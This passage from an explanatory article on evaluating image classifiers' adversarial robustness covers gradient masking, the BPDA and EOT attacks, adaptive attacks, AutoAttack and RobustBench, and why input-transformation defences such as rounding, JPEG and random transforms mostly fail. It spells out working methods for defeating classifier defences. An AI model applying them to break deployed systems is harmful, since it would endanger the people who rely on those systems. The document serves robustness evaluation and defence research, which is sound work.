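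If his explanation carries over, the drop in superposition that Gorton and Lewis measured may be partly a by-product of discarding fragile features. An internal transformation that only spread the existing features further apart might then improve robustness less than adversarial training does, because an attacker could still use the fragile features.

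## How is robustness tested when a transformation is part of the network?

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which makes it impractical for large ones. Researchers therefore report accuracy against the attacks they try, and a transformation can make those attacks fail without making the network more robust.

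### A rounding step with no gradient

Suppose a network g(x) = f(T(x)), where T rounds every colour value to one of eight levels, and f gives the wrong label as soon as one pixel rises above its value of 88. T turns 88 into 73. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8 can raise the pixel to 92, which T turns into 109, so g gives the wrong label.

PGD doesn't find this perturbation. With z = T(x), the chain rule gives the gradient that PGD uses as

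∇ₓL = J_T(x)ᵀ ∇_zL,

where J_T(x) is the table of slopes of T, one for each pair of an output and an input. Between jumps all these slopes are zero, so the product is zero whatever f does. PGD never leaves its random starting point, and the "robust accuracy" it produces is just accuracy under random noise.

The rounded network can be as fragile as the original. If pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 255, an attacker brightening pixels can push 56 of the 256 possible values across a rounding threshold, and each of those changes by 36 levels. The average change is about eight levels per pixel, the same as without rounding.

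### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this a shattered gradient. Their remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real T forwards, but substitutes a smooth function S that resembles T when computing the gradient:

∇ₓL ≈ J_S(x)ᵀ ∇_zL, evaluated at z = T(x).

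Rounding changes each value only a little, so the attacker can use S(x) = x. The slope of S is then 1 everywhere, and the formula reduces to the gradient of f at the rounded image.

1. Round the current image to get z.
2. Run f on z and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z.
3. Use that gradient to take a PGD step on the unrounded image, and pull any value outside the budget back to the limit.
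4. Return to step 1.

In the example, the gradient of f at 73 indicates that a brighter pixel would raise the loss. With steps of two levels, the attacker raises the pixel from 88 to 90, which leaves the output of T unchanged, and then to 92, where the output jumps to 109.

The approximation S is good if it stays close to T and slopes the same way over the range of changes the attacker can make. If T inverted the colours before rounding them, S(x) = x would push every pixel in the wrong direction, and the attacker would need S(x) = 255 − x. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp for an encoding that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros.

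BPDA usually needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each gradient is slightly wrong. The substitute S should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used S in both passes, the attack became many times weaker or stopped working, because it then targeted f(S(x)), a different network.

The attacker tests each finished image on the real g, so a poor choice of S can cause the attack to miss real adversarial examples but can't produce false ones. A BPDA attack may therefore fail because S is a bad choice rather than because the network is robust.

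### Expectation over transformation

Random transformations cause a different problem. Suppose T crops the image in one of two ways, chosen with equal probability each time. With the first crop, brightening a certain pixel raises the loss by 3 per level. With the second, it lowers the loss by 1. On average, brightening the pixel raises the loss by 1 per level, so the attacker should brighten it. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. If it computes the gradient from a single random crop at each step, it brightens the pixel about as often as it darkens it, and the changes tend to cancel.

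Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws r₁, …, r_n of the randomness:

∇ₓ E_r[L(f(T_r(x)), y)] = E_r[∇ₓL(f(T_r(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓL(f(T_{rᵢ}(x)), y).

With ten draws per step, the average in the example has the wrong sign only about 5% of the time. The first equality holds when f(T_r(x)) is differentiable for each draw. The sampling error in the last part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The draws must come from the distribution the defence uses. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough against a defence that randomly deletes activations. If the random step also has no gradient, the attacker can apply BPDA within each draw.

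Randomness also makes it less clear what robust accuracy means, because the network may classify the same image differently on two runs. If an adversarial image fools the network on 80% of runs, the network is right 20% of the time when tested on a single run. But if the attacker has to fool it on all ten of ten runs, the attack fails about 89% of the time. Athalye and colleagues also applied the ten-run rule to the defence that deletes activations, and its accuracy still fell below 10%. A similar question, whether an attacker may fix the random draws, is behind a dispute about purifiers that use diffusion models.

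Some purifiers run a network many times in a row, and a gradient computed through all these steps can vanish or explode. An attacker can use BPDA to avoid differentiating through them. The attacker can also search only among images that the purifier leaves unchanged, by writing x = h(z), where h is differentiable and T(h(z)) = h(z). The attack then needs only the gradient of f(h(z)).

### Two surveys of broken defences

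Athalye and colleagues tried these attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The nine were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access, except those that came with proofs. Seven relied on gradient masking. The attacks completely circumvented six of these, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. They partially circumvented the seventh, a purifier for handwritten digits, which kept 55% accuracy.

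The two defences with usable gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and testing supported their claims. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and a variant that needs less computation kept 15% at about half that budget.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Almost none did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the new tests were good enough. They selected thirteen recent defences from three major conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Most were no more robust than a baseline network. The designers of twelve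 agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences by hand, so breaking all of them doesn't show what fraction of published defences fail. They claim only that the original tests didn't support the reported numbers, not that the ideas behind the defences are worthless. I think it matters more that they needed no new techniques. PGD, BPDA and EOT were all well known, and the designers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

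The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. Most were close to plain gradient descent, with a loss chosen to suit the defence. They included the transformation wherever possible and, when a defence had many parts, targeted mainly the one or two that mattered.

The choice of loss caused many of the failures. A higher loss should always mean a stronger attack, and Tramèr and colleagues call a loss with this property consistent. For example, an attacker may have to fool both a classifier and a detector that rejects suspicious images. If the attacker maximises the sum of a score for each, the search can keep improving the detector's score after the detector accepts the image, while the classifier still gives the right label, and even a perfect search would then fail. For several defences with detectors, a better attack was to pick a real image from another class and perturb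 x until its internal activations matched that image's.

Many papers claim that combining a transformation with adversarial training makes a network more robust than either does alone, but Tramèr and colleagues often found the combination less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training can't find adversarial examples through the transformation, the network doesn't learn to resist them. Comparing the network with the same one adversarially trained without the transformation would reveal this loss of robustness.

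No single attack defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. When evaluators use several attacks, they should count an image as robust only if every attack on it fails. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another succeeds on the other half, accuracy is 50% against each attack alone but 0% against the two combined.

### What the attacker knows

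An attacker who knows nothing about the network can query it, or make adversarial examples for a different network and hope they transfer. One who knows the classifier f but not the transformation T can run PGD on f. One who knows the whole pipeline g can attack it directly.

Researchers call these settings black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they use the terms inconsistently. In Gupta and Passerone (2025), *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, for example, a grey-box attacker doesn't know the architecture and trains a substitute network on the available data. This attacker differs from one who knows f but not T. Athalye and colleagues prefer to list what the attacker has: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm and data, the random draws or only their distribution, and query access. They argue that a convincing test should give the attacker at least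 the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

One of the nine defences from 2018 shows how much the choice of attack affects measured accuracy. It resizes each photograph at random and pads it with zeros at a random position, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its designers tested it against attackers who ignored the randomisation, assumed a single fixed combination, or assumed a small fixed set of combinations. The strongest of these attacks reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) to sample from the full distribution of combinations, and accuracy fell to 0%.

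An attack on f alone tests whether T disrupts perturbations made without considering T. This is useful to know if attackers can't find out about T, but T may not disrupt other perturbations. One purifier in the 2018 survey had a claimed accuracy of 46%, which fell to 9% when the attack took the purifier into account.

Limiting the attacker's computing time doesn't make a defence more robust. If finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds for one network and one second for another, the first is slower to attack but has just as many adversarial examples.

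### Where to measure the budget

The perturbation budget has to apply to the image before any transformation. Many networks begin by subtracting an average from each pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, this step turns a perturbation of 8/255 into one of 32/255. An experimenter who applies a budget of 8/255 to the rescaled values is therefore testing a perturbation of only 2/255 in the original image.

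That error is easy to correct because the conversion factor is constant. A nonlinear transformation has no constant conversion factor. For example, rounding each pixel to one of eight values turns a change of 8 levels into a change of 0 or 36. If an experimenter adds perturbations of up to 8 levels after the rounding, the attack can use values that rounding never produces, but it can't use the jumps of 36 that a real attacker can cause. Its success rate can therefore be higher or lower than that of an attack on g. Transformations of activations raise the same problem, because a distance between activations doesn't correspond to a fixed distance in pixels.

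The measured size of a perturbation also depends on the version of the norm. In one of the 2018 tests, the same perturbation measured 0.05 as a root mean square and 0.01 in the normalised units the defence's designers used.

### Checking that the attack works

A simple way to check an attack is to raise its budget until accuracy reaches zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy stays above chance at that budget, the attack is failing. Accuracy should also fall steadily as the budget grows.

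Another check is to run the attack for more steps. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost about four more points of accuracy when PGD ran for twenty steps instead of seven, so seven weren't enough. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, until the results stopped changing. But stable results alone don't prove that a network is robust. PGD gives the same result at every step on the rounding network because its steps never change the input. A clearer warning sign is a one-step attack that succeeds more often than a many-step attack.

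White-box attacks should also beat black-box attacks, since an attacker with full access can do everything a less informed attacker can. If random sampling, queries or transferred examples succeed where gradients fail, the gradients are misleading. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) applies this check to a fast form of adversarial training. Two further attacks, one of which uses no gradients, found nothing that two versions of PGD had missed, which the paper describes as consistent with no gradient masking.

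*Auto-ART* (2026) describes software that checks for masking automatically. It detected masking in 11 of 12 networks known to have it, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is 64% to 100%. These checks can show that an attack isn't working properly, but a network that passes them may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack combines four attacks so that different laboratories can run the same test without tuning it. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other a ratio of score differences, which doesn't change if the network multiplies all its scores by a constant. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that doesn't use gradients, and Stevinson and colleagues used it on their toy networks.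 Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier ones failed.

Small changes to this procedure affect the score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and tests a quarter of the images, and its accuracies are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench.

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on submitted networks at fixed budgets, which for the L∞ norm are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. It excludes three kinds of defence:

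- **Networks whose gradient is generally zero**, such as those that round their inputs. Attacks without gradients are weaker, and BPDA is hard to standardise because someone has to choose S.
- **Networks with random steps.** EOT isn't always enough against them, and their answers can vary from run to run.
- **Networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input.** Computing gradients through the solution is very difficult or very expensive.

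Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these kinds, unless they come with proofs, often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. They acknowledge that the exclusions could bias the leaderboard, and they plan to lift them if a reliable standard test appears. The leaderboard currently excludes rounding and many purifiers, so a missing entry isn't evidence that such a method fails. Without an entry, the method's published accuracy depends on the skill of whoever designed the attack.

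AutoAttack also issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. Croce and colleagues added this warning after finding that gradient-based attacks had greatly overestimated the robustness of a k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer.

In April 2026, the adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues had the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, at 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The same network with MeanSparse added ranks first in Bunzel's comparison, which uses only AutoAttack, but second on RobustBench, because RobustBench also counts its accuracy under PGD with BPDA. The pattern is the same on RobustBench for CIFAR-100.

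| Adversarially trained network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, MeanSparse appears to improve robustness under the standard attack, but the improvement disappears when the attacker replaces MeanSparse with a smooth function. The differences are a few points, far smaller than the collapses of 2018, but large enough to change the order at the top of the leaderboard. They also show that a standard attack can overestimate the robustness of a new component.

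Evaluators found a larger overestimate by using transferred adversarial examples. A network with an added block based on differential equations had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when evaluators also used adversarial examples made for the network it was built from. By contrast, the network of Mądry and colleagues still has 44.04% accuracy under attack, less than two points below the figure they published in 2017.

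The highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet appears to be 71.0% under AutoAttack, reported in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). The network has one billion parameters and was trained on one billion images. The 30 robust ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison have a mean robust accuracy of only 46.69%, and the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks have a mean of 53.44%. On clean images, the CIFAR-10 networks are also about 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

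### Measuring representations directly

Researchers can also compare activations without using labels. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) start with an image and a reference network. They adjust random noise until it produces nearly the same activations in the reference network as the image does. Then they give both to a second network and measure how similar its activations are for the two inputs. A score near 1 means the second network's activations are also similar, so the two networks share invariances.

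Two ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts scored 0.61 or 0.56, depending on which network was the reference. Two adversarially trained networks scored 0.93 and 0.94. A standard comparison of activations on unaltered images did not show this difference, giving 0.97 for the ordinary pair and 0.94 for the adversarially trained pair.

When Nanda and colleagues chose the adjusted images to make the second network's activations as different as possible, the scores fell below 0.1 for both pairs. High average similarity therefore doesn't rule out severe disagreement in the worst case, which is what matters for adversarial robustness. The adjusted images can also be far from the originals, so the scores don't correspond to a perturbation budget.

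Nanda and colleagues describe high invariance as necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since the network's answers must also be correct. The claim that it is necessary needs qualifying, because activations can change a great deal without changing the margin if they move in directions that have no effect on later layers.

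## Do hand-designed input transformations work?

Most hand-designed input transformations that looked robust in their first tests lost all or nearly all of that robustness against attacks designed to account for them. One modest exception is averaging a network's scores over a few fixed flips and crops of the image, which adds about two percentage points to the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

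### Rounding and thermometer codes

In 2017, Xu and colleagues proposed rounding an image's colour values (bit-depth reduction) and smoothing the image, mainly to detect adversarial examples. If rounding changes the network's scores a lot, the image is suspect.

Suppose T divides the range from 0 to 255 into ten equal bins and replaces each value with the centre of its bin. Each bin is 25.5 levels wide, with nine thresholds between the bins. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can push a value across a threshold if the value is within 8 levels of it on either side. The values within reach of a threshold therefore cover 9 × 16 = 144 of the 255 levels. If pixel values are evenly distributed, the attacker can push about 56% of them into another bin.

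Rounding erases the perturbation of the other 44%, but a value that crosses a threshold moves by 25.5 levels. These two effects nearly cancel, as in the earlier example with eight levels. Only half of the 56% can cross a threshold in the direction the attacker needs, so the average shift is 28% of 25.5, or about 7.2 levels, a tenth less than the original 8. Rounding to bin centres also shrinks the range of colours by a tenth, from 255 levels to 229.5. For a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, margin and sensitivity shrink by about the same factor, so rounding makes it barely more robust.

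Rounding works much better when pixel values stay away from the thresholds. Most pixels in a scanned digit are nearly black or nearly white, so with two levels and a threshold in the middle, a perturbation has to be almost half the full range to change their rounded values. Photographs also have pixels with values near the threshold, and a small perturbation can change how those round.

Thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives the network a separate input for each threshold. Each input is 1 if the pixel value is above that threshold and 0 otherwise. With the nine thresholds above, a value of 100 becomes 111000000. The network can give each input its own weight, so its response to brightness no longer has to follow a straight line. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as the purpose of the encoding.

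But raising the value from 100 to 103 crosses the threshold at 102 and gives 111100000. A perturbation of three levels has changed one input by the largest possible amount. Thermometer encoding was one of the six defences from 2018 whose accuracy Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9% or less.

### Removing fine detail

Smoothing replaces each pixel with the average or the median of its neighbourhood. This removes isolated specks, but if an attacker brightens a whole neighbourhood by 8 levels, the average and the median both rise by 8. A 3 × 3 median filter also leaves a checkerboard of +8 and −8 on a flat area unchanged. Each pixel has the same sign as its four diagonal neighbours, so five of the nine values are equal and the median is the centre pixel's own value.

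Guo and colleagues (2018) proposed more elaborate filters. In total variation minimisation, one keeps a random subset of the pixels and looks for a simple image z that agrees with them, by minimising

‖k ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z),

where k is 1 for the pixels one keeps and 0 for the rest, λ is a constant, and TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. An edge between a region of brightness 50 and one of brightness 200 adds 150 to a row's total, whether the edge is sharp or gradual. A perturbation that alternates between +8 and −8 along 100 pixels adds 1,584, so the minimisation removes it and keeps the edge. A perturbation that shifts a whole region by 8 levels adds almost nothing to TV, so it survives.

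Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, choosing patches that resemble those in the input. The result contains no perturbed pixels, but the choice of patches still depends on the perturbed image, so an attacker can change which patches match best. These filters were also among the six defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

JPEG compression, which Guo and colleagues tested too, cuts an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) computes the coefficient of each pattern,

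D(u, v) = Σ B(x, y) · K_{u,v}(x, y), summed over the 64 pixels,

where B holds the pixel values, u and v are the horizontal and vertical frequencies, and K is a product of two cosines. JPEG then rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size, with larger steps for high frequencies. At quality 50, the standard table for brightness has a step of 16 for the lowest frequency and 99 for the highest. A highest-frequency coefficient below 49.5 therefore becomes zero.

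Random noise of up to 8 levels per pixel typically produces coefficients of about 5, so JPEG removes nearly all of it at high frequencies. An attacker can produce larger coefficients by matching the signs of the perturbation to those of one wave pattern. At the lowest frequency, changing each pixel by 8 levels adds 64 to the coefficient, which is exactly four quantization steps, so the perturbation survives unchanged. At the highest frequency, the same change adds about 53. If the block had no detail at that frequency, JPEG rounds this up to 99, nearly doubling the perturbation.

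*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) tested JPEG compression at quality 50 in front of four ImageNet classifiers, with an attack budget of 4/255. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 had 74.1% accuracy on clean images. PGD reduced this to 35.5% when the attack didn't account for the compression, and to 0% when it used BPDA and EOT. This adaptive attack also reduced the other three classifiers to 0%. *Shield* (2018), which proposed another JPEG defence, had warned that it didn't expect people to use compression in isolation.

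### Does compression make attacks stronger?

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* that compression makes networks more vulnerable. Their attacker perturbs the image after compression, so the network receives C(x) + η, where C is the compression and x is the original image. A JPEG defence instead compresses an image that has already been perturbed, so the network receives C(x + δ). Attacking after compression requires no gradient through JPEG, and the perturbation budget applies to the compressed image.

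In Evans and colleagues' main example, a one-step attack leaves a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-100 with 23.4% accuracy on the original images and 8.5% on the compressed ones. They describe the attack budgets as identical, but the differences in accuracy are much smaller in their own measurements at four matched budgets.

| Attack | Budget 0.02 | Budget 0.04 | Budget 0.06 | Budget 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
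| One step, original image | 42.10% | 22.80% | 10.03% | 4.50% |
| One step, after JPEG | 38.20% | 19.50% | 8.46% | 3.80% |
| PGD, original image | 28.50% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD, after JPEG | 22.10% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The 8.5% appears here at a budget of 0.06, while an accuracy of 23.4% on the original images would correspond to a budget just under 0.04. At equal budgets, the gap for one-step attacks is at most 3.9 points. It shrinks as the budget grows, although Evans and colleagues write that it widens. The budget labels are also inconsistent, since their main CIFAR-100 results give the same 10.03% for a budget of 0.03. In those results, accuracy under PGD is 4.73% after JPEG compression and 0.01% without it, so compression weakened the attack.

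The ImageNet differences are larger. ResNet-50's accuracy under the one-step attack, for example, was 52.5% without compression and 32.6% with it. But the default settings make both attacks stronger after JPEG compression. The one-step attack's budget doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. PGD's budget rises from 2/255 to 0.02, a factor of about two and a half, and its steps increase from five to ten. If these defaults applied, the comparison mixes the effects of compression and a stronger attack.

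Compression can also cause errors without any attack, so the necessary control is accuracy on compressed but unperturbed images. Evans and colleagues tabulate this only for ImageNet, where JPEG at quality 25 lowers accuracy by 9 to 14 points. Their attacks use quality 55, which is milder. For CIFAR-100 they say only that the loss is moderate. A loss of four points would be enough to explain the whole gap for one-step attacks at matched budgets. The same control is missing for adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks, whose accuracy is 4.5 to 8.2 points lower under PGD after JPEG than under ordinary PGD at 8/255.

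To explain the effect, they measured the share of an image's neighbourhood that the network labels correctly, and found that it fell as compression became stronger. But they chose 100 images that the network classified correctly, and if they checked this before compression, the network may have misclassified some of the compressed images themselves, even before any move away from them. Choosing images that the network classifies correctly both before and after compression would separate a loss of accuracy from a loss of robustness.

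Their theoretical argument has the inequality backwards. Proposition 1 states that the robust radius r, the distance from the image to the nearest error, satisfies

r ≤ m(C(x)) / (L_f · L_C),

where m is the margin and L_f and L_C are the Lipschitz constants of the classifier and the compression. By the margin rule, this ratio is a lower bound on the radius, not an upper bound. Suppose the margin is 1 and falls by 1 per unit of perturbation on the way to the nearest boundary, but by 10 per unit somewhere else nearby. The proposition would put the radius at 0.1 or less, though it is actually 1. JPEG doesn't have a finite Lipschitz constant across its rounding thresholds either, because its output jumps there.

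Evans and colleagues also reversed the order, attacking the original image and then compressing the result. CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.9%. They computed the attack without accounting for JPEG compression, and compression defences usually show this kind of recovery before anyone adapts the attack to them.

### Principal components, frequencies and geometry

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of images varies most, and a PCA defence deletes all the others. This can improve robustness in the earlier example, where the classifier gives two equally informative coordinates, A and B, weights of 4 and 40. A typical image has A = 1 and B = 0.1, so the margin is 8, the L∞ sensitivity is 44, and the classification stays the same for perturbations up to 0.18. PCA deletes B because it varies less. The margin and the sensitivity are then both 4, and the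 classification stays the same for perturbations up to 1. If the two coordinates vary independently, deleting B also raises the clean error rate from 0.2% to 2.3%.

However, PCA ignores the labels. If B were the only coordinate that differed between the classes, PCA would still delete it and keep A. The attacker can also perturb the directions that remain, and because PCA is linear, PGD can compute exact gradients through it. Deleting too many directions also lowers clean accuracy. In tests by Evans and colleagues, PCA with 22 components reduced ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 80.1% to 54.1%.

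Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, replaced the first layers of several image classifiers with the discrete cosine transform that JPEG uses, but without the rounding. This is an invertible change of basis, so it keeps all the information in the input, including any perturbation. Any gain in robustness has to come from what the rest of the network learns.

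On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the DCT raised ResNet-18's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 57.6% to 67.2% at a perturbation budget of 0.003 and from 14.4% to 31.4% at 0.01. On CIFAR-10, it raised a DenseNet's accuracy under attack from 19.6% to 58.4% at the smaller budget but lowered its clean accuracy from 79.2% to 77.1%.

Replacing the DCT with a trainable layer of the same size lowered clean accuracy on Imagenette only slightly, from 80.8% to 79.6%, but lowered accuracy at a budget of 0.01 from 31.2% to 5.8%. Fixing only the lowest-frequency patterns, which record the average colour of each block, and training the rest gave a robust accuracy of 26.4%. The trainable layer could in principle have learned the DCT, so the difference lies in what ordinary training produces. A fixed layer that passes on block averages seems to steer the network towards coarse patterns.

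These budgets are about a tenth and a third of the usual 8/255. The DenseNet's accuracy drops to 18.5% at the larger one, so little would probably remain at 8/255. Liao and colleagues also attacked the DCT coefficients directly, and accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero in most cases. But a budget of 0.003 on the coefficients allowed pixels to change by up to 0.122, about four times the usual budget. This test is much harsher than the first, so its results aren't evidence against the gains at small pixel budgets.

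In *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Through Intelligent Data Transformation*, Ciocco, Bouaynaya and Mandayam (2024) use geometric transformations to prepare the input for a network of any architecture. They report more robustness to random and adversarial noise than a conventional network has on raw images. The abstract doesn't name the attack or its budget, or state whether the attacker took the transformation into account, so the claim can't be compared with results under adaptive attacks.

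### Random transformations

An attacker can tailor an attack to a fixed transformation. Raff and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2019 with the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which randomly picks several transformations, their order and their strengths for each image. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and conversion to greyscale among the transformations BaRT uses. Raff and colleagues tested BaRT against a combination of EOT and BPDA and claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

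*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) found that this attack was weak. Raff and colleagues couldn't release their code or weights, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette with a budget of 16/255. BaRT's accuracy on clean images was 88.1%. When the attack used a small trained network to approximate each transformation's gradient, as in the original test, accuracy was 52.3%. Treating every transformation as if it did nothing in the backward pass reduced accuracy to 36.5%. Using exact gradients where they exist and approximations elsewhere reduced it to 25.2%.

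The approximating networks failed partly because each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while cropping and enlarging a 224 × 224 image can move pixels much further. Errors also built up because the attack passed gradients through several approximations in a row. BPDA failed here because of a bad substitute, and a cruder substitute would have revealed the problem.

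BaRT's settings might have been poor, so Sitawarin and colleagues also built the strongest version they could. They used a pool of 33 transformations, all with usable gradients, and searched automatically for the best probabilities and strengths. On Imagenette, this defence had 70.8% accuracy under standard EOT and 6.3% under their own attack.

Their attack mainly reduces the noise in the gradient. Standard EOT computes a loss for each random draw and averages the losses. They instead averaged the scores across draws, then computed the loss as the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class. They also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, and combined several running averages of past gradients. The running averages alone lowered accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes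 together lowered it to 51%. The attack needed more than a thousand steps before its results levelled off.

| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attack at 16/255 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Tuned random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| The same with adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |
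| Adversarial training alone | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |

On CIFAR-10, random transformations without adversarial training keep 29.9% robust accuracy, far more than an undefended model. But adversarial training alone gives higher clean accuracy and robust accuracy 15 points higher. Combining the two gives less robustness than adversarial training alone on both datasets. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to the attack used during training, which they had to limit to 50 steps and which produced only weak adversarial examples.

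AutoAttack performed badly on these networks. Combined with EOT, it left 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette, compared with 70.8% under the standard EOT attack. AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image after the network's first wrong answer, which makes sense if the network always gives the same answer. A random network may have made that mistake by chance and can classify the same image correctly on the next run.

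Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), give a more general reason to expect random transformations to fail. A network that has never seen swirled or zoomed images classifies them badly, so the designer trains it on transformed images until it tolerates them. Let T_r be the transformation with random draw r. If the network becomes completely tolerant, then

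f(T_r(x)) = f(x) for every r and every x.

The equation also holds for perturbed images, so every adversarial example for f is also one for the defended network, and the randomness gives no protection. Real networks tolerate the transformations only partly, and mostly on images like those in training, so some protection can remain. Making the network more tolerant improves its accuracy on clean images but reduces this protection. Gao and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and invariance.

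They also re-tested random cropping, random rescaling and the random deletion of activations, and found that most such defences aren't random enough to withstand even standard PGD. If most random draws give the same direction for moving a pixel, PGD's many small steps average over the draws without EOT. Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded from their own attacks that adding randomness rarely helps unless a defence has a principled reason for using it.

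### Hiding the transformation from the attacker

Randomness is more useful against attackers who can only send queries. Such an attacker changes the image slightly and checks whether the loss rises. With a random transformation D in front, the attacker observes the loss of D(x) instead of x,

L_observed(x) = L_real(D(x)),

and random variation can hide the effect of a small change. Gao acknowledged in a talk on the 2022 paper that random transformations still make black-box attacks harder. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out that they can also change the answers to clean images, whereas a defence that alters only the reported loss leaves those answers alone.

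Another option is to keep the transformation secret, but attackers can often guess common transformations. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) proposes encrypting the input with AES, a standard cipher, before classification. AES replaces each block of 16 bytes with an encrypted block that depends on a secret key. Changing one byte scrambles the whole encrypted block, so T is extremely sensitive to small changes, and an attacker without the key can't predict what the network will receive. The protection depends on keeping the key secret, and an attacker with full access would have it.

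### Averaging over transformed copies

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) averages a classifier's scores over the original image and flipped and cropped copies of it. The flips and crops are the same every time and have exact gradients, so AutoAttack can run on the whole system without approximations.

An undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 improved from 16.2% to 29.8% robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255, and its clean accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.4%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 1.7%. Seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks gained an average of 2.0 points of robust accuracy at the full 8/255, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The strongest improved from 63.3% to 64.6%. On ImageNet, a network attacked at 16/255 improved from 4.2% to 6.4%.

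The margin rule explains why averaging can help. Suppose the margins of n copies are equal and their gradients all have length G, with a cosine similarity of ρ between each pair. The average margin is unchanged, but the length of its gradient is

G · √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

With eight copies and ρ = 0.9, this is 0.96G, so the perturbation has to be about 5% larger under the L2 norm. With ρ = 0.5, it has to be a third larger. The gain depends on how much the best attack differs between copies, and it probably doesn't differ much between flips and small crops of the same picture.

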